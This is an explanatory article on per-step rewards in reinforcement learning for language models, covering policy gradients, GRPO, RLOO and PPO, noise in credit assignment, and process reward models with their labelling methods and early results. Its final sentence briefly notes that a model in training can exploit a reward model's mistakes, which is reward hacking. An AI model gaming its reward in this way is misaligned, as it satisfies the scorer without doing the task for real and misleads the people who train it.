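# Per-step rewards in reinforcement learning for language models: process reward models, multi-turn agents and the evidence

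## How is a language model trained with one reward per answer?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and using an algorithm to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through it late in training, when they can already predict text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and write a passable answer to most questions. The model writes answers, and the score of each answer is called its reward. Usually each answer gets exactly one reward, after its last token. Per-step rewards instead score single pieces of reasoning, or single moves in a longer task.

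The reward can come from people's preferences or from checking the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used one of the simplest possible rules, which gave a reward of 1 if the final answer extracted from the text matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), RLHF came first, in 2022 and 2023, followed by training on checkable reasoning problems, and since 2024 researchers have applied the same methods to agents, which are models that use tools and act over many exchanges.

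### From a score to a change in the model

A language model takes the prompt and the text it has written so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token. Because the picks are random, the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Training depends on this variation because it works by comparing answers.

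In each round of training, the current model writes answers to a batch of prompts (Hu and colleagues used 128 prompts, with 64 answers to each), and the scorer assigns each answer a reward. For every token in every answer, the algorithm computes the small change to the model's parameters that would make that token more probable, then multiplies that change by a weight. It adds up the weighted changes and applies the sum to the model. The slightly altered model then writes the next batch of answers.

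The formula behind this is the policy gradient, and it takes only a few lines to derive. The aim is to raise J(θ), the average reward of the model's answers, where θ stands for its parameters. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are far too many possible answers. Nor can anyone differentiate the reward itself, since a checker that outputs 1 or 0 has no slope to follow. What does change smoothly with the parameters is the probability p(y) of each answer y. So the gradient of J is the sum, over all answers, of R(y)∇p(y). And since ∇p = p∇log p, that sum equals the average of R(y)∇log p(y) over answers sampled from the model, which a computer can estimate. Finally, p(y) is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

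∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the text so far, aₜ is the next token, π is the model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) and E is the average over sampled answers. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make the token more likely. Ψₜ is the weight on that token, which equals R in the derivation above. A positive weight makes the token more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a zero weight leaves its probability unchanged.

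Other quantities can take R's place. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), a paper on teaching simulated robots to walk, lists six candidates for Ψₜ. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the same list for language models. Arguments over per-step rewards are largely about which number to use in R's place.

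The crudest choice is the return, the sum of all the rewards in the episode, which runs from the prompt to the end of the answer. A better choice is the return-to-go, which counts only the rewards from token t onwards. A token cannot affect earlier rewards, so leaving them out removes noise from the gradient without changing its average. But when the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is the same for every token and equals the full return, R.

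The value of an unfinished piece of text, V(sₜ), is the return-to-go that the current model achieves from there on average. With rewards of 1 and 0 it has a very concrete meaning: the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it carries on from this point. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the same expectation once the model has added the token aₜ. The difference is the advantage:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

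Suppose a half-written solution leads to the right answer 60% of the time, but 75% of the time after one particular continuation. That continuation has an advantage of +0.15. Schulman and colleagues point out that using the advantage as the weight gives almost the least noisy gradient possible. Nobody knows the true advantage, so algorithms have to estimate it.

Advantage estimates usually start from a baseline, a reference score that the algorithm subtracts from the return. Suppose a reward model scores nearly every answer between 7 and 9. Without a baseline, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, including the poor ones, and pushes only slightly harder on the better ones. If the algorithm subtracts 8, the update pushes down the answers that score below 8. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, provided that the baseline does not depend on the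 token in question. The subtraction adds a term whose size is b times the sum of π∇log π over all possible tokens, where b is the baseline and π is each token's probability. This equals b times the sum of ∇π, which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. The value is a natural baseline, and return-to-go minus value is the simplest estimate of the advantage.

### One action or a thousand

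There are two ways of looking at a sampled answer, and they lead to different baselines.

The first treats writing as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting in stages. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward at each stage. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) applies this model to text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, so an answer of a thousand tokens involves a thousand decisions. Appending the chosen token gives the next state. The reward is 0 at every token except the end token, which receives the whole of R.

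The bandit view treats all of that as one decision. It is named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, where each pull of the lever gives a payout and nothing carries over to the next pull. The prompt is the situation, the entire answer is a single pull, and R is the payout.

Both views describe the same text with the same probabilities, and they give the same gradient if every token's weight is R, but they differ in the baseline. When the whole answer is one action, it has one advantage, which the algorithm copies to every token. Treating each token as an action means that a thousand-token answer passes through a thousand states, each with its own value, so each token can have its own advantage even though the answer receives only one reward.

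Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for the bandit view in RLHF because only complete answers receive a real reward, so modelling partial ones has little point. In their experiments on dialogue and summarisation, a plain policy gradient beat the more elaborate algorithm PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. These tasks have fairly short answers, so the result may not carry over to reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

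PPO is usually paired with the token view, and GRPO and RLOO with the bandit view, which is roughly how Lambert sorts them in *Lecture 3*. But PPO can also be used with the bandit view. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with PPO, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the setting as a "bandit environment". *SPPO* (2026) also uses PPO, but gives the value network only the prompt, so that it predicts one number for the entire answer, namely how solvable the problem is.

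### Four answers to one problem

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, shows the bandit view at its barest. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, devised it for mathematics and later used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

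Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Say there are four answers, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A right answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Every token in the first and fourth answers then has weight +1, and every token in the second and third has weight −1.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when most answers in the group are right or most are wrong. For rewards of 1 and 0 with a share p of right answers, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If one answer in eight is right, this is 0.33, so the right answer gets about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38, and the rare success changes the model a lot. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division because it favours questions that the model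 nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert is not sure that dropping it is purely an improvement, since a lone success on a hard problem may be exactly what the model should learn from. Dividing also changes what the training maximises. With large groups, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), training maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the chance of a right answer. This function rises steeply when p is near 0 or 1.

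If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to this part of the update. That happens often. For *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. They got a mixture of right and wrong on only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other. (The shares depend on how strong the model is, of course, as well as on the problems.)

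RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the *other* answers. In the same group of four, a right answer gets 1 − 1/3 = +2/3 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, but this hardly matters in practice. Han and Hu show that using the plain group mean, without the division, only multiplies the gradient by a constant, (G − 1)/G for G answers, which a higher learning rate can offset.

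PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is older than GRPO and was the usual choice in early RLHF. It trains a critic, a second network that predicts the value at every token, and uses that prediction as the baseline. Suppose the critic predicts a chance of success of 0.5 at the start of a correct answer, 0.3 midway and 0.9 near the end. In the simplest version, the tokens at those points get weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. PPO usually uses generalized advantage estimation instead, which blends short-range and long-range estimates. The critic is typically another large language model, which takes up memory, so part of GRPO's appeal is that it needs no critic.

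PPO's other main ingredient has nothing to do with the critic. Generating answers is slow, so it pays to take several update steps on each batch, but after the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio ρ of its probability now to its probability at the time of writing, and maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the setting that Hu and colleagues used, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more probable than it was. A token with a negative advantage gets none once it is 20% less probable. GRPO kept this clipping, and RLOO in its basic form has none.

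"One reward per answer" is not strictly accurate, because RLHF normally penalizes each token for drifting away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. PPO includes this penalty in the token's reward, so tokens in the middle of an answer also have small rewards. These rewards don't measure whether the reasoning is good, and training on checkable answers often omits them, as Hu and colleagues did.

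### Why the discount factor is 1

Reinforcement learning usually also uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It multiplies a reward by γ for every time step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. Training a language model on single answers normally sets γ to 1, which leaves rewards undiminished by delay. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) and *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treat this as the standard choice.

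Discounting doesn't arise in the bandit view, because a single action leaves no delay to discount. In the token view, it shrinks the return for early tokens. If the only reward is a 1 at token 1,000 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the last token has a return-to-go of 1 and the first has one of about 0.00004. But the reward is for the answer as a whole, and Lambert argues that there is no principled reason to count its opening for less than its ending. Discounting would also give the first token of a short correct answer a higher return than the first token of a long correct one, which is an odd preference to build in if the aim is long and careful reasoning. Hu and colleagues report that with γ below 1, answers got shorter and final performance suffered.

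Schulman and colleagues used γ differently, to make the gradient less noisy while accepting some bias. They noted that when γ is below 1, the bias remains no matter how accurate the critic is. For language models, the reduction in noise has not seemed worth the added bias, though Lambert thinks discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose actions are separate decisions spread over time.

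### Outcome and process, step and turn

An outcome reward is a single score for a finished answer or a finished task. A process reward is a score for one unit of the work along the way. Within one answer, that unit is the step, which is one piece of reasoning, often a line or a paragraph, such as a single manipulation in an algebra solution. When the model works as an agent, for example by running code, reading the error message and trying again, the unit is usually the turn, which is one complete response from the model followed by the environment's reply. A turn can contain many steps, and each step can contain many tokens.

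The two views of an answer also apply to whole tasks. If each complete response counts as one action, *SeeUPO* (2026) explains, a single-turn task is a bandit problem and a multi-turn task is a Markov decision process. In a multi-turn task, the next state is no longer found just by appending the model's output. Zhang notes that it now depends on what a tool or a web page returns, which can vary between runs, and that the model may see only part of the environment's state.

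How often a reward arrives is separate from how finely an algorithm divides the credit. PPO with a critic can give each token its own advantage even when there is only one outcome reward. Conversely, a scorer could grade each step of a ten-step solution, and an algorithm could add up the grades and apply the same total to every token.

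## Why does one reward say so little about each step?

Giving every token the same weight produces the right update on average. A step that helps turns up more often in successful episodes than in failed ones, so over many episodes the algorithm raises its probability more than it lowers it. A step that makes no difference turns up equally often in both, so the increases and decreases cancel, but only over many episodes. In any single episode, the algorithm still raises or lowers the probability of every irrelevant step by chance. With a shared reward, the algorithm can only work out which actions caused a result, which is called credit assignment, by averaging over many episodes.

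### Ten choices, one of which matters

Suppose an episode consists of ten yes-or-no choices. The model makes each one independently, with a probability of 0.5 for "yes". The reward is 1 if the third choice is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", regardless of the other nine. Each choice has its own parameter θ, a logit, which sets the probability of "yes" to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At a probability of 0.5, the derivative of the log-probability of the model's choice with respect to θ is +0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no".

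With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, every choice in a successful episode has a weight of +0.5, and every choice in a failed one has −0.5. For the third choice, "yes" goes with success and contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the gradient. "No" goes with failure and contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5), which is also 0.25. The decisive choice therefore contributes 0.25 every time, while each of the other nine contributes +0.25 or −0.25 at random.

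Nine independent contributions of ±0.25 have a combined standard deviation of 0.25 × √9 = 0.75, three times the signal. Averaging over n episodes divides this noise by √n, so nine episodes reduce it to the size of the signal. With T choices, the noise is 0.25√(T − 1), and reducing it to the size of the signal takes T − 1 episodes.

Exact per-step advantages would remove all this noise. The chance of success is 0.5 before the third choice and either 1 or 0 after it, so that choice has an advantage of ±0.5. The other nine choices never change the chance of success, so their advantages are 0. Every episode then gives the same gradient, 0.25 for the third parameter and 0 for the rest, so one episode is enough to estimate it exactly.

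A perfect critic removes only part of the noise if the algorithm uses it just as a baseline. From the fourth choice onwards, its prediction equals the reward, so return minus value is 0 and the noise is gone. At the first two choices it can only predict 0.5, so the noise there stays the same.

### How far the example carries

The figure of nine episodes depends on the baseline and the policy. Without a baseline, the same calculation gives 19 episodes. If the model were 99% certain of each of the nine irrelevant choices, their combined noise would be about 0.15, which is below the signal even in one episode. A lot of text is like this, since the next word is often nearly certain. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that a token's gradient shrinks towards zero as its probability approaches 1. The noise therefore depends on the number of open choices in an answer,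 which can be far smaller than the number of tokens.

Real steps also depend on each other. If the first irrelevant choice determines the other eight, those eight add almost no noise. But a language model uses the same weights to produce every token, so a random update to its phrasing can also disrupt its algebra.

Usually several steps matter, and the number of episodes needed depends on how they combine. If the reward is the share of the ten choices that came out "yes", the number is again nine. It is far higher if every step has to be right. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) analyses a chain of choices in which one mistake ruins the episode. Measuring the advantage of a correct step takes roughly 1/((1 − p)²P) rollouts that include that step, where p is the probability of getting it right and P is the probability that everything after it goes right. For the first of ten coin tosses,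 P is 1/512 and about 2,000 such rollouts are needed. But if each of the nine later steps is 99% reliable, P is 91%, and the length of the chain hardly affects the number of rollouts.

### Is a 100-turn task 100 times worse?

Zhang's survey estimates that when a 100-turn task has only a success-or-failure reward, each action's signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times lower than it would be in single-turn reasoning. Zhang argues that the variance from one action is proportional to (R − b)², where b is the baseline, and that the total variance from T actions is T times as large. A later section of the survey contradicts this. There, Zhang writes that the variance depends on the baseline, on the episodes the model produces and on how the gradients of different actions vary together, and that it "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier".

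The later statement is correct. Stretching the ten-choice example to 100 choices increases the total variance, and the number of episodes needed, roughly in proportion to length. The noise, measured as a standard deviation, grows only with the square root of length, which makes it about 10 times the signal. The variance from any single action doesn't grow, since an irrelevant choice contributes ±0.25 whether the episode has ten choices or a hundred. So "100 times" can describe the total variance under particular assumptions, but not the variance per action.

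The comparison also treats a whole single-turn answer as one action, although the algorithm applies its update to each token. By Zhang's own figures, DeepSeek-R1 uses about 23,000 tokens on a hard competition problem, and a 64-turn programming task in one study took about 131,000, less than six times as many.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows that, under stated assumptions, this part of the variance grows approximately linearly with length, and adds that successes may also become rarer as tasks get longer. But measurements suggest that length alone is a poor predictor of this variance. Li and colleagues used token probabilities to estimate the summed squared gradients of whole answers. These totals differed widely between answers of the same length, and among answers to the same problem, the longer ones tended to have lower totals.

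Long tasks are still hard. One reason, given in *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), is that a shared baseline estimates the chance of success at the start of the episode, and the real chance may be very different after several tool calls. Agents trained on one reward per episode have also been found to settle into repetitive behaviour, a failure called the "echo trap". Zhang first presents it as a demonstration of the noise problem, but later describes it more cautiously as evidence from one study, not a general scaling law.

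### Why a shared reward can be good enough

One remedy is to sample more answers, because the noise averages out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that when rewards are 1 or 0, the GRPO update for a prompt is the average gradient direction of the right answers minus the average direction of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Anything equally common in right and wrong answers cancels out. In the ten-choice example, a right and a wrong episode always differ on the third choice, but they also differ on four or five of the others by chance. With 32 right and 32 wrong episodes, the irrelevant choices nearly balance.

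The other remedy is easier prompts, which raise the success rate. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, show for a simplified model that with a reward only at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio (here, squared signal over variance) grows in proportion to the number of samples times the success rate. The ten-choice example behaves similarly. If the decisive "yes" has a probability of only 1%, and the baseline is the new average reward of 0.01, it takes about 324 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Exact per-step advantages would cut this only to about 97, because the model would still succeed in only about one episode in 100.

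Motwani and colleagues tested this by chaining grade-school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next problem, and rewarding only the final answer. Before training, a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. Training only on five-problem chains lowered this to 1.5%. With the same amount of computing power, a curriculum that began with single problems and lengthened the chains in stages raised it to 9.8%. In their theory, the number of samples such a curriculum needs scales with chain length in the same way as when every step is rewarded.

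Larger groups have diminishing returns, though. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 rollouts on 7-billion-parameter models. Models learned more from each problem with larger groups, but smaller groups gave better results when compute was limited. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026), increasing rollouts per problem from 1 to 64 raised accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points across six pairings of model and dataset. *BroRL* (2025), however, reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving began to improve again with more rollouts per prompt.

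In *SALT*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the diminishing returns. They raised the group size from 2 to 256 and measured how strongly the answers' updates added up instead of cancelling. This measure levelled off because many answers pushed the model along the same few directions with opposite signs. Extra answers often don't add the new information that the averaging argument assumes.

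A better baseline can reduce the number of answers that training needs to sample per problem. Li and colleagues compute a separate baseline at each token position by weighting each answer's reward by the squared gradients that answer has accumulated so far. This requires no critic or step scores. With this baseline, training with 4 answers per problem did about as well as with 32 and used roughly two-thirds fewer tokens.

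### Groups without contrast

GRPO and RLOO get no learning signal from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G answers is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table shows how quickly this chance rises for hard and easy prompts. Its last column, from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, gives the group size at which the average update reaches 95% of what an unlimited group would produce.

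| Success rate | Chance that 8 answers all agree | Group size needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 11 |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | 14 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 36 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 69 |

A prompt can also be too easy, because one that the model almost always solves is as uninformative as one that it almost never solves. The same paper applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates. At a group size of 8, 44% of groups would have no contrast. At 64, 17% would still have none, partly because the model had solved 11% of the problems in either all or none of 64 attempts. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples replacements, which requires extra generation.

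*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every answer failed and the model's relative performance. That alone doesn't show that groups of all-failed answers hold training back, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, using groups of four answers per question. In the run they logged, all four answers got the same reward in 69% of the groups. Average accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% with groups of four, but reached 81.7% with groups of eight.

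They then replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline, giving every right answer a weight of +1 and every wrong answer −1. With groups of four, accuracy rose to 73.8%, although individual runs ranged from 65% to 90%. With groups of eight, it was 85.8%. The update now lowers the probability of every answer in an all-wrong group, which on average moves some probability towards right answers. So the rewards in an all-right or all-wrong group do carry information, but subtracting the group's own mean removes it.

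Groups in which nearly all the answers get the same reward cause a different problem. If only one of eight answers is right, GRPO gives it a weight of about +2.65, as calculated earlier. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that on a hard problem this answer may be a lucky guess. GRPO then reinforces every token in it with that large weight, including the tokens in wrong steps.

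## How does a process reward model score the steps of an answer?

A process reward model (PRM) gives each step its own score, so a wrong step can score low even when the final answer is right. It is usually a language model retrained to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step is good.

### Cutting up the answer and reading off the scores

The first task is to split the answer into steps, usually at line breaks. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to write one step per line so that line breaks would mark the steps. Other models don't always write this way. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected solutions from twelve models and found that some consisted of short fragments and others of long paragraphs with several deductions in each. They deleted all the line breaks and had a language model insert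 new ones at logical boundaries.

Dividing a solution at its logical boundaries may not matter much. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut solutions into pieces of roughly a sixteenth of the average solution length, regardless of where the cuts fell, and still got a useful PRM.

The PRM then reads the whole answer in one pass. At the end of each step it outputs a probability r that the step is good, based on the problem and the steps so far. Lightman and colleagues had the PRM predict an ordinary token that stood for the label. A newer design, which Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe, puts a special marker after each step and feeds the network's internal state at that marker into a small classifier. In both designs, training pushes r towards a label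 y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, by minimising the cross-entropy

−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

With r = 0.9, this penalty is about 0.1 if the label is 1 and 2.3 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

Choosing between whole answers requires combining each answer's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores together. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. The product slightly favours short answers. For example, five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, while ten give 0.60. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, and in their tests it worked almost as well, solving 77.6% of problems against 78.2% for the product. Gadetsky and colleagues used the score of the last step.

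Depending on the training labels, a PRM's score of 0.6 for a step can be either the probability that the step is correct or the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there. Neither probability directly measures how much the step changed the outcome. Zhang classes PRM scores as proxies for that effect unless someone has calibrated them against actual continuations or interventions.

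### Labels from people

The most direct way to get labels is to pay people to read solutions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it contained a false statement or if the solution could no longer reach the correct answer without undoing that step. The researchers labelled every step before the first major mistake correct and the rest incorrect. After removing about 20% of the data as unreliable, they had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

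Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for doubtful cases such as a valid step that was a poor idea. For nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. Zheng and colleagues explain that later steps are hard to label because a step can apply valid algebra to a wrong number, and it is unclear whether to call that step correct.

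Reading obviously bad solutions wastes labellers' time, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Because of the selection, only about 14% of the solutions that people labelled end in a correct answer.

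### Labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it several times, and compared the final answers with the known correct one. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer.

Suppose that 3 of 8 continuations from a step reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded. The soft label is the share that succeeded, 3/8 = 0.375. The soft label estimates the value of the unfinished solution, which is the probability that the model that wrote the continuations will complete it correctly. The estimate is rough, because 3 successes in 8 are compatible with true success rates from about 9% to 76%.

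These labels depend on what the model does after the step, so a correct step can get a low label. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct first step on a very hard problem, the soft label will be around 0.05. All eight continuations will fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the hard label will usually be 0.

If 60% of continuations from a wrong step on an easy problem correct the mistake or get past it by luck, the step's soft label will be around 0.6, far above that of the correct step on the hard problem. Its hard label will almost certainly be 1. Even if only 10% of continuations recovered, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of eight did, making the hard label 1.

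More continuations make the soft label more precise, but they make false positives in the hard label more common, because a single success is enough to mark a step as correct. Wang and colleagues saw this when they marked 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by hand. Hard labels from four continuations were 86% accurate, and accuracy fell as they added more. That test used a 70-billion-parameter model on easy problems. The actual dataset used a 7-billion-parameter model with eight continuations and included harder problems, so its labels may well be less accurate.

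On hard problems, a continuation that ends in the right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were sound. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers and found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% of those from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, which reaches olympiad level.

It is not clear whether soft or hard labels make a better PRM. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference when they used the PRM to choose among answers. Luo and colleagues measured how often PRMs classified individual steps correctly, and found 70.1% accuracy with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones.

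Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues labelled around 440,000 solutions, which at six steps each would take more than 20 million continuations. Luo and colleagues, at Google, reduced the computation with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first. A 16-step solution takes about four rounds of continuations instead of 16. OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations in a tree and searches them for errors too, giving priority to wrong answers that branch off at points where most continuations succeed.

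With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, while the step-by-step method produced 200,000. The search still relies on the hard label at every split, so a single continuation that reaches the right answer by luck can send it into the wrong half. The method also needs problems with known answers.

The paper's main result is a rise from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems for Google's Gemini Pro, but a plain majority vote among 64 answers already reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores added the last 2.2 points. Using a PRM trained on PRM800K instead added 0.4.

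### Labels from language models

A language model can also judge each step of a solution, as a human annotator would. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 16 independent critiques of each solution, and a majority vote among the critiques decided each step's label. The researchers then trained a smaller model to write such critiques itself. They also marked 788 steps by hand without seeing the labels. The majority vote matched their marks on 89% of steps, while a single critique matched them on 76%.

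Showing the critic the reference answer helped, but not as much as voting. On *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues' test of error-finding, a PRM trained on single critiques scored 63.9 out of 100. One trained on critiques written with the reference answer scored 66.4, and one trained on the votes scored 67.5. Rahman and colleagues think the reference answer led the critic to judge steps by the outcome, accepting flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejecting sound ones when it was wrong. Continuation labels have much the same fault. Asking the PRM to explain each verdict didn't improve its error-finding.

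*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used critiques and continuations to check each other, keeping a solution only if both methods placed the error at the same step. This left about 40% of 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these found errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the critiques.

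Gadetsky and colleagues dispensed with both human labels and reference answers. They insert a "+" after each step of a solution up to a suspected error, put a "−" after the suspect step, and read off the probability that a language model gives to each mark. The score for "the first error is at step j" is

S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σₜ₍ₜ<ⱼ₎ log p⁺ₜ

where p⁺ₜ and p⁻ₜ are the probabilities of the two marks after step t. Say a three-step solution has p⁺ values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. An error at step 1 then has probability 0.1, and one at step 2 has 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An error at step 3 has 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, and so does the possibility that there is no error. The second step is the clear suspect.

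Scoring one solution at a time gave poor results, so the researchers put several marked solutions into one long text, where the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. The joint score could become very high simply because every solution had its error marked at the same place, so they added a correction. They then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built on the same language model, to favour error positions with high joint scores. After training, the PRM scores each solution separately. Another way to avoid step labels, known as implicit process rewards, is to derive step scores from a model trained only on final answers.

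### What the early experiments compared

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one case, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total.

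Much of their process feedback came from training the model to imitate complete solutions written by people, which shows it good steps without scoring its own. For outcome feedback, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those with the right answer, a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration. They also trained a PRM and an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer will be right, and used each to select solutions for training.

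| Training, and how the final answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| RL on final answers; outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying, then RL with outcome reward model; same model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Copying, then RL with PRM; same model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

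The first two rows show the paper's best-known finding, that process feedback led to fewer reasoning errors but a similar rate of final-answer errors. The reasoning-error figures are noisy. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater were enough.

The last two rows are less well known and more informative about PRMs. In reinforcement learning, the PRM did no better than the outcome reward model. One reason may be that the outcome reward model had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and they warn that the effect may be specific to this kind of problem.

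Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and tested only how well a reward model could pick one from up to 1,860 samples per problem. The process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, well ahead of the outcome reward model, which only slightly beat a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

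The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. A smaller experiment therefore used the large PRM to label identical sets of solutions, either step by step or as a whole. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

None of this involved reinforcement learning, and the paper states that it makes no attempt to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Later work often fails to separate selecting solutions from training the model. Rahman and colleagues, for example, cite Lightman and colleagues, *Math-Shepherd* and Uesato and colleagues together as evidence that PRMs outperform outcome-level supervision at improving reasoning. Of the three, only *Math-Shepherd* reports that a PRM gave better final answers in reinforcement learning. A PRM that selects well among a fixed model's solutions may still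 be a poor training signal, because a model in training can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes (reward hacking).

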